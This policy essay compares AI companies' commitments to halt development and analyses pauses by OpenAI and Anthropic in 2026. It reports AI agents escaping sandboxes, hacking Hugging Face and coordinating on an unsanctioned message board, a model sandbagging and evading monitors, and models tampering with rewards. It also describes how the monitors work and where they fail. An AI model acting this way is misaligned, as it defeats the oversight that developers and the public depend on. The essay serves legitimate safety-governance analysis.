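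Meta's framework has two weak points. Its summary table sets a looser condition than the main text, allowing development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta also promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". If Meta could not build or afford SL5, lacking it would not breach this security requirement, though Meta would still have to show that the overall risk was low enough.

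Meta also gives a practical reason why security and development can conflict. A team needs fairly broad access to a model to work on it, so sufficiently strict limits on access to the weights would make that work impossible. A developer in this position might have to stop even though it knew how to secure the weights.

### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR's comparison also includes the provisions of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI as they stood in December 2025. Microsoft's is the broadest, promising that if the company finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". This clearly covers the case where nobody can build the safeguard yet, and it would allow a pause of any length. The wording refers to mitigation practices in general, so another company's invention could end Microsoft's pause. Microsoft still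 decides for itself what counts as sufficient mitigation.

If a model reaches one of Amazon's critical thresholds and the available protections are inadequate, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has implemented better ones. The passages METR quotes contain no promise to stop training such a model.

xAI uses numbers. It will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. The system must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie. These criteria are much easier to apply than "acceptable risk", but a model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time on MASK would pass. The numbers make it clear when a halt on release ends without showing that the model is safe.

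### The provisions compared

The table covers the main provisions. None of them limits how long a halt can last or sets a date for review, so each halt continues until the developer meets the condition for ending it.

| Framework | What triggers a halt | What must stop | Who decides | What ends it | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, quoted by METR | A model needs third-level safeguards that are missing, and interim measures are not enough | Release; also training of similarly capable models if security is missing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures | Safeguards in place; for training, also evidence that security is sufficient | Nothing in the halt provision; staff receive summaries of reports |
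| OpenAI, 2023 | Critical risk despite safeguards | Development that increases capabilities; release stops at a lower level | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | Safeguards reduce the risk to high | Nothing in the halt provision; board and staff can see reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical ability in one of three areas | "Further development" | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | Findings for major deployments |
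| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | No explicit halt; a model reaches a threshold and fails the conditions | External release; some high-risk internal use | An unnamed governance function | Google finds the remaining risk acceptable | Nothing in the conditions; Google aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta, version 2 | Critical risk | Development and deployment | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Meta defines, implements and validates safeguards | A report for each closed or open release |
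| Microsoft, quoted by METR | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Not named in the provision | Mitigation practices catch up with the risk | Nothing in the provision |
| Amazon, quoted by METR | A critical threshold with inadequate safeguards | Deployment | Not named in the provision | Amazon identifies and implements adequate safeguards | Nothing in the provision |
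| xAI, quoted by METR | A failing score on either benchmark | Deployment | Not named in the provision | Passing scores | Nothing in the provision |

METR counts eight policies as having conditions for halting development, but only five of them firmly promise a halt when safeguards are missing. The twelve policies fall into three groups on this point.

- **"Will halt": five.** Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 each promised to stop development in stated circumstances if their safeguards were inadequate.
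- **"May pause": two.** Magic, a company that develops coding models, firmly promised to halt development if its dangerous-capability tests were not ready in time. For a model that proved dangerous, however, it listed delaying or pausing development only as a measure "in the worst case". The chipmaker NVIDIA referred to mechanisms for pausing "when necessary".
- **Silence: five.** Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere had no provision for halting development. Google DeepMind belongs here on a strict reading, although METR counts its conditions for proceeding as a halt provision.

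Two of the five firm promises have changed since then. Anthropic has replaced its policy, and Meta's promise now allows the company to proceed only if it meets certain conditions, which still commits it to stopping when it cannot meet them. Of the six current frameworks in the table from companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI's, Meta's and Microsoft's therefore commit the company to halting development, while Google DeepMind's, Amazon's and xAI's do not. None of the six merely reserves the option to pause. This assumes that the Microsoft, Amazon and xAI texts have not changed since December 2025.

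All six companies restrict release in some way. Internal use gets less attention, even though a model could sabotage its developer without ever reaching a customer. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers more activities. Signatories agree to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. But they also define the tiers of risk themselves, so they keep their discretion.

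### The case for leaving details open

Companies have a reasonable argument for not writing detailed rules in advance. Google DeepMind says it "cannot always anticipate" which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches a threshold. By then it will know more about what the model can do and who is likely to attack it. A detailed list written years earlier might require obsolete tools, or force a company to stop because it lacked a measure that no longer mattered.

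Precise rules have gone wrong. Anthropic later had trouble showing that its tests provided its sixfold safety margin. Magic promised to adopt a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. That threshold is easy to check, but a programming score is at best an indirect sign of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

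This argument justifies leaving the choice of techniques open, but not leaving out the goal. Google separates the two in its own approach to security by adopting the aims of RAND's security levels without committing to RAND's list of measures, which it expects to change. A developer can promise to withstand a certain kind of attacker long before it knows which hardware it will use. OpenAI could have described its Critical standard this way in 2025 by stating which attackers and failures the safeguards had to deal with, how much risk could remain, and what evidence it would accept.

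A company can decide before it has seen the model how it will handle internal use, what safety research it will allow during a halt, and what it will tell the public. These are decisions about how to run the company, so scientific uncertainty doesn't explain why a framework should be unclear about them.

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer has better evidence, but it also has a valuable product that it wants to finish and sell, so this is a bad time for it to start writing its own test for resuming work. In 2025, OpenAI could have left the technical details open and still named an outside reviewer who would have to approve them.

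## What a pause plan would contain and what could end a pause

A developer that stops training still has staff, computers, customers and bills, and it needs to know what would allow it to start again. Anthropic addressed part of this in its first policy, in 2023, by promising to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", or a long delay between training a model and releasing it. During a pause, the company would build the missing security or other protections. Its partners would keep the models they already used, which would have passed their safety tests.

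Anthropic did not state how long a pause it should be able to afford or how much money it would set aside. Its Responsible Scaling Officer was to report to the board every quarter on whether the company was carrying out its commitments, noting any deficiencies. Anthropic later dropped the financial promise. In the May 2025 version, it promised instead to write procedures for pausing training, rehearse them, and warn staff that pauses might happen. Its published summaries of its October 2024 and March 2025 changes do not mention the removal.

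Anthropic's optimism may be part of the explanation. In May 2025 it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", and it expected to need its strictest restrictions only rarely. Rehearsals are sensible preparation for a pause of a few weeks, but they do not help a company survive a year without a new product. The main text of the July 2026 version contains neither the financial promise nor the rehearsals, although Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where it has not committed to do so.

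*Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's comparison of company policies with the UK government's guidance, recommends that other companies also plan for a pause. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised that the company would concentrate on solving the safety problem, but that promise leaves most of the practical questions unanswered.

### What a plan has to settle

The most urgent decision is what to do with the model that crossed the threshold. This should have been fairly easy under Anthropic's 2023 scheme, because its tests included a safety margin, so a model that triggered a pause would still be slightly below the level that worried the company. If a model overshoots that margin, the developer has to choose between deleting the weights and storing them in isolation. Deletion prevents theft, but it destroys an expensive model, evidence about how the danger arose, and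 the best available subject for safety research. Even then, the people who trained the model would know how to make another. Isolated storage, which Anthropic allowed in 2025 as an interim measure, avoids these losses if it is secure enough. A plan should also cover the copies the developer saved during training, since some may be almost as capable as the final model.

A company can usually keep selling its existing models during a pause, but they become less predictable if the pause is long, because users find better prompts and tools that get more out of the same weights. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required it to test a model thoroughly again once six months of such improvements had accumulated, so a pause longer than that would have meant retesting its existing products. If a product proved more dangerous than expected, Anthropic's 2023 policy was to stop supplying new customers and check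 existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly.

A pause plan has to specify whether research on better training methods stops too, because most of the staff could not switch to building the missing safeguards. Anthropic expected the security for its third safety level to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Even if a harder standard took three times as many, at least two-thirds of the company would be working on other things, and somebody who designs training methods cannot become a specialist in secure hardware within a month. If those researchers spend the pause finding more efficient ways to train models, the developer may resume with a much larger jump in ability than it had planned for, and its safeguards will be late again. In 2023, Anthropic promised to plan for a pause in "scaling",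 which it defined to include better algorithms as well as more computing power, but the details mentioned only pausing training and delaying releases.

Spare computing power raises the same problem, because the developer could use it for safety experiments, customers or research that makes the next model stronger. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI "shifted resources towards safety" during its August pause. A pause plan would set beforehand how much computing power goes to each use.

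A pause plan would also need a budget. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a month and earns $2 billion from the models it already sells. If a pause saves it $400 million a month, it still loses $600 million a month, and a reserve of $10 billion lasts a little under 17 months. The money runs out sooner if customers leave for competitors' newer models. A pause that depends on a reserve therefore has a time limit even if the framework does not set one. To pause indefinitely, a company would have to break even on its existing models or find backers to cover the losses. Long contracts for chips and electricity make this harder, so planning has to begin when the company signs them, well before a model crosses a threshold.

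Finally, the developer has to decide whom to tell. In 2025 Anthropic promised to notify part of the US government if a model needed more than its basic protections. Under the July 2026 version of its framework, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model its staff are using poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. A model that it was storing but not using would not trigger this duty. A developer that announces a pause warns other developers and lets outsiders check whether it keeps to the pause, but it also reveals to rivals that a powerful ability is within reach. It can limit this problem by disclosing the danger it found and the work it has stopped, but not how it trained the model.

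### Safety research on a model that is unsafe to run

A developer may have to run a dangerous model to build the safeguard that would make it safe to run. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, for example, neither staff nor customers could use a model at the third level until experts had attacked it for at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject without getting help that significantly enabled a catastrophe. Read literally, this rule was circular, because the experts could not attack the model unless Anthropic ran it. In October 2024 the company changed the rule so that internal use and safety testing required access controls and monitoring instead.

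Some safeguards are harder than others to develop without the model they are meant for. Securing the weights is hardly any harder without it, because engineers can build a data centre, store random numbers in place of the weights, and hire people to try to break in. Protections against misuse are more difficult. A developer can train its classifiers with the help of a weaker model, but the final test needs the real one. Evidence of alignment is the hardest to get, since the developer wants to know how that particular model behaves.

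Researchers can use the previous generation of models instead. This is much safer, but the older model may lack the behaviour they need to study, such as recognising a test and hiding what it can do.

During a pause, developers can also work at a smaller scale. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This approach works well if dangerous tendencies grow gradually as training scales up, but the smaller runs may be falsely reassuring if those tendencies appear suddenly.

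The remaining option is to run the dangerous model in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, assigns sandboxes to the research stage, and alignment tests and close monitoring to the stage when staff begin using a model. But a sandbox is itself a safeguard and can fail. Heath reported that OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped from one. Sandboxes are especially hard to rely on when the model's dangerous ability is hacking.

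A pause plan needs to define which research may continue. OpenAI's 2023 exemption for "safety-enhancing development" defined that research by its purpose, which is easy to interpret too broadly because training that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable as well. It would be better to set limits that somebody can check. For example, the developer could cap the computing power for this research, keep it on isolated machines, record every output, and stop if the model's general abilities improve.

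### Three kinds of exit condition

A developer can tie the end of a pause to a date, a particular safeguard, or the level of remaining risk. If the safeguard is never built, this choice affects whether and when the pause ends.

| Exit condition | Example | If the safeguard never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Dated review | The board reconsiders the pause after 90 days | The date comes anyway, and the board must extend the pause or resume without the safeguard |
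| Specified safeguard | Training resumes when a list of security controls is in place | The pause lasts until somebody builds the controls or the developer changes the list |
| Demonstrated level of risk | Training resumes when the developer shows that attackers are unlikely to steal the weights | The pause lasts unless the developer reaches the same level of risk by other means |

Setting a review date ensures that somebody looks at the evidence, but it does not specify how safe the model has to be. The rule for ending the pause also matters a great deal if the board cannot agree. Training restarts if the pause lapses unless the directors renew it, whereas the model stays on hold if the pause continues until they vote to end it.

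A condition for ending a pause is easier to check if it lists specific safeguards. Anthropic set such a condition in 2023, when it promised that if a model came close to the next safety level, training would not resume until the company had defined that level and implemented its containment measures. However, a developer might install every safeguard on the list and still be vulnerable to a new attack, or it might wait years for one that no longer matters. If nobody can build one of the safeguards, the developer will be tempted to take it off the list.

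A pause keeps to the framework's original standard only if it ends when the developer shows that the risk is acceptable, because that is what the required safeguards were meant to achieve. The developer can't meet this condition by waiting or by installing the wrong controls, but it can use a safeguard that nobody had thought of when it wrote the framework. The developer may never meet the condition, in which case the pause is permanent.

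Developers can combine these conditions. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to both implement its security standard and establish that the standard was sufficient for the model. Under its July 2026 policy, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it would delay development until either it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk or it no longer believed it had a significant lead. A competitor could therefore end this pause by catching up, even if the model was no safer.

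### Safety cases and earlier warnings

A developer that has to demonstrate a level of risk needs an accepted way to do it, and the usual proposal is a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and that each one covers deployment in a particular context. A developer could therefore leave a pause in stages, because it may be able to justify letting five researchers use a model on isolated machines long before it can justify a public release.

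In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that frameworks require a safety case at least before further development, before internal use and before release. If a model showed certain warning signs, the developer could not scale up or deploy until the safety case showed that the system was safe.

Pistillo points out that frameworks already rely on one kind of safety argument, that a model is not capable of causing the harm. A developer generally can't make that argument once its model crosses the threshold. It then needs a harder one, for instance that its controls would contain the model even if the model tried to cause harm. Pistillo acknowledged in 2025 that AI safety cases were still "best-guess" arguments compared with those in aviation or nuclear power, and that nobody could guarantee a system's safety in the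 real world. If a framework required strict proof, a developer whose model showed the warning signs would have to stop and could not say when it would resume.

OpenAI has since adopted part of the idea. In its guidelines of September 2026, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and thought it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation, because new complexities emerge at each level of ability. It still wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarizes the guidelines in detail. The documentation covers the training itself, the sandbox and the monitoring. Another employee then looks for weaknesses and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief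 scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

The guidelines also provide for pausing again. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert, training pauses automatically. If somebody discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

This is much better than a rule that only tells the company to halt, because one unconvinced executive can block a run. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines, as 卜 describes them, also specify who must be convinced but not how low the risk must be, so two conscientious executives could apply very different standards. OpenAI's later proposal for thresholds shared by all developers has a similar gap. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor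 a model, but OpenAI has not settled what a developer must do to pass.

Pistillo's other proposal would start the process earlier by replacing broad capability thresholds with "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that a model must have before it can do the dangerous task. Standards bodies would agree on a list, and developers would commit in advance to protective measures for each skill. A developer would then have more time to build the safeguard. Its model would also be less dangerous when the pause began, so its researchers could do more with it safely.

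Pistillo considers the objections that researchers may not understand AI abilities well enough to identify the intermediate steps, that experts may disagree about which ones matter, and that an international standard typically takes about three years to develop. He suggests starting with the skills experts already agree on and working through the Frontier Model Forum before the slower standards bodies. That seems feasible for some dangers, but three years is about as long as safety frameworks have existed. If nobody can build a required safeguard, earlier warnings don't solve that problem, and they make the pause begin sooner and last longer.

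### A complete exit condition for weight security

A full exit condition is easiest to write for security, because testers can attack the security without running the model. Suppose a developer has trained a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic required such a model to have, at a minimum, security that protected its weights from states, but it had not yet written the standard. If the developer chose RAND's SL4 as its target, the exit condition might read as follows, with illustrative numbers.

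1. The developer stops training any model with as much effective compute as the halted one. It may sell its older models, and it may use the halted model only for recorded safety research on an isolated network.
2. To resume, it must show that most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups would fail to steal the weights, even with an employee's help. It may choose its own methods.
3. An outside team gets an ordinary engineer's access and 90 days to steal a file of random numbers as large as the weights. The team must fail, and so must a different team in a second exercise.
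4. Copying the whole file out must take at least ten times as long as the defenders took to notice their slowest-detected intrusion. If the file is 2 terabytes and the machines can send out 1 megabyte a second, copying takes about 23 days, so the defenders have to notice every intrusion within about 55 hours.
5. A reviewer with no financial interest in the developer examines the list of likely attackers, checks a sample of the controls and publishes a conclusion. Training resumes only if the reviewer agrees.
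6. The board reviews the evidence every six months and publishes what is still missing. The halt continues until the developer has met every condition.
7. Approval expires after a year, and the halt returns at once if somebody finds a way around the controls.

Several of these elements come from existing policies. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for expert attackers, sampled audits, independent checks of the threat analysis and yearly re-approval. Under its 2026 policy, outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, but they comment on its risk reports rather than approve decisions.

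The tests would give outsiders definite results to examine, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough despite its gaps. A state could spend years on an attack instead of 90 days. The calculation about copying speed also doesn't cover a thief who compresses the weights or carries out a storage device.

The developer might also fail for a reason outside its control, such as needing hardware that no supplier can yet deliver. The board would then report publicly every six months that the same item was still missing, and the developer could keep to the condition only until its money ran out.

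## What OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused in 2026

OpenAI had delayed the release of finished models before 2026. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and it spent seven months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. According to the newsletter mtslive, August 2026 was the first time the company announced limits on further training and on its own use of a model.

OpenAI stopped work because its tests suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and because other OpenAI models had recently broken into another company's systems. Only the Astra finding involved the halt provision, so the case is evidence about safety frameworks only to the extent that this finding led OpenAI to stop.

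### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested AI agents, which are models that work through tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that protect its public products, a step that Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* describes as part of the testing procedure. The agents escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* reports that Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, thought the agents were seeking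 a better score and did not have a longer-term scheme.

OpenAI immediately stopped its research computers from running frontier models in any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code and then decided job by job what else could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. During that time, its staff extended the monitoring and attacked the research environments to find weaknesses.

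OpenAI was slowing its research before it announced anything about Astra. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

### Astra from the first warning to release

OpenAI gave the first public warning on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It tightened the controls on Astra with isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

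By 18 August some of Astra's training and evaluation met the requirements. Many other jobs had yet to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then determined that Astra was a Critical risk, but the company had written only that the model "may meet" the threshold. The halt provision applies to models that have reached Critical, so a developer that only suspects its model has reached that threshold has more freedom.

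OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in a single statement that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also hinder users who wanted to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

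The evidence for the Critical finding was strong. Astra found flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them so that the model could run commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary account.

Outside testing also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results from FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 17 percent. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class, even though GPT-6 Astra was rated Critical.

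### Which event stopped what

OpenAI has explained its actions differently at different times. On 18 August it cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for its new safeguards. It also told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, however, it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the break-in to harden its infrastructure. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who also attributed the companies' change of attitude to the break-in.

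The break-in probably caused the emergency shutdown and the two-week pause, while the threshold caused the additional restrictions on Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes events in that order. After the break-in, OpenAI imposed strict controls on training and evaluations. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all of Astra's tool use, and required new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them.

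OpenAI wanted a safer training environment and more evidence of alignment before it went ahead with its largest run, which was for future versions of Astra. Both concerns probably contributed to the delay.

Without the break-in, OpenAI might have restricted Astra but continued reinforcement learning on its other new models. The broadest pause in the case therefore followed an accident, and the framework led only to a narrower one.

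### The safeguards OpenAI relied on

OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that read the model's activations each time it produces a token, which is a short piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems that examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. With 12,000 chips, for example, it could run models on about 10,000 and would need the other 2,000 to monitor them.

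This extended the earlier system, which had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. It is also expensive enough that a developer under competitive pressure would be tempted to do less of it.

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks in order to limit misuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for prohibited hacking help in the company's tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and can restrict suspicious accounts.

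The comparison with the older model may also somewhat overstate the improvement. According to the system card, the fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from AI attackers instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes the results more informative about new attacks.

OpenAI tested for misalignment with honeypots, which are tempting targets planted to see whether a model will attack them. In the hardest ExploitGym tasks, it gave the models a chance to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

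A clean record in such a test does not rule out rare failures. If OpenAI had run 100 tests, a model that misbehaved 3 percent of the time would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of passing them all. Developers run agents many thousands of times, so even a rare failure would eventually occur. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to state that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also advised readers to consider the results alongside evidence that the model recognises tests.

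Later in September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on.) This shows that the improvement OpenAI found in its honeypot test did not extend to every kind of unauthorised attack, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's result, since the situations were different.

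The monitoring had a weakness too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, and could sometimes get past them when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the monitors were supposed to be the second line of defence if alignment failed, and a misaligned model would have a reason to evade them.

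### Whether OpenAI kept to its halt provision

OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Development of Astra slowed considerably but did not stop, because OpenAI suspended only the work that failed its new requirements.

A lenient reader could say that this was enough, because OpenAI no longer had a reason to halt a job once it had specified controls for that job. OpenAI also acted while the finding was still uncertain, which is more cautious than waiting for proof. A stricter reader would object that on 7 August the framework had no Critical standard for any job to meet, so OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until it wrote one.

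The timing makes the stricter reading hard to apply. OpenAI defined its new security requirements in the weeks after the break-in, while it was already implementing them. When it released Astra, it planned to rewrite the framework but had not yet added a Critical standard. By the time it formally found that the model was Critical, it had restarted the large run and judged the safeguards sufficient. It therefore never officially had a Critical model whose safeguards were missing, which is the situation the halt provision was written for.

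OpenAI itself decided that the threshold had been met and that the safeguards were adequate. It planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's abilities, but assessing a model's dangers does not give outsiders the power to block its release.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic a good first step, but thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing at the two companies. He wanted the whole industry to slow down predictably and verifiably, instead of through "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism of ad hoc decisions fits the Astra case well, because nobody outside the company could have predicted from the framework which work would stop or what would allow it to resume. His criticism of the controls is harder to judge, because OpenAI had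 added several, but another agent escaped from a sandbox less than three weeks later.

### What the UK government's tests found

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports the most demanding outside test of Astra's hacking ability so far. The paper describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had been through a security review. The testers did not plant any route into the network, so a model had to find its own way in.

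Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing power.

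The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team defended the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore do not show that an ordinary customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

The tests support OpenAI's decision to call the model Critical. They also show that if a user got around the safeguards, or a thief copied the weights and removed the safeguards, only the target's own defences would remain. The tests provide no evidence on how likely either is, so they cannot settle whether OpenAI was right to end its pause.

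### Anthropic's pauses over the summer

In mid-August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed that it had paused some of its own work after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Judging by the dates, part of that pause was probably under way when the company made its earlier claim.

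Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models and briefly stopped running its own. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks and tools a model practises with, for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It adapted the version used in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitoring. By the end of August it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but it kept some environments off until staff had reviewed them or it had deployed an updated classifier.

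This is a fairly good way to end a pause, because each environment has its own condition for resuming, so the safe ones don't have to wait for the rest. Anthropic had used a stricter version in April, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using, and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job.

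The July incidents happened anyway, so a developer can meet a clear exit condition that leaves out something important. Anthropic later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about environments as false alarms, and that its monitoring had largely missed evaluations run by other organisations.

Anthropic also tested its explanation for the misbehaviour by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating or could be exploited. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Several public models all misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. The result suggests that better training environments can prevent some serious misalignment, so developers can build at least part of the missing safeguard. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

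### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent assigned to look up information reached a public chatbot outside its sandbox by exploiting weak filtering of DNS, the system that converts website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it 3 minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026).

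OpenAI considered the escape less serious than earlier ones, but its response was broader. It paused training and evaluation of its newest models, and any other use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as usual. OpenAI blocked the route at two separate layers and abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened. It planned to start a new run with more alignment measures. The old run had already penalised this sort of escape, but the penalty had not prevented it.

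OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or about 11 days. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, places the decision on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. If the pause began that day, it lasted about six days.

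OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It did not identify the safeguards in that statement, and a developer's own confidence is one of the weakest conditions for ending a pause because outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI also expected to pause again as AI developed, so it at least treated pausing as a normal part of the work.

During the pause, OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The company was willing to say publicly that a model had failed its internal standard, even with a product ready to sell.

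OpenAI followed with more specific safeguards in November. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. Staff can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. An exit condition could have included all three measures, and outside reviewers could have tested them before training resumed.

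### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Customers kept the models they already had.

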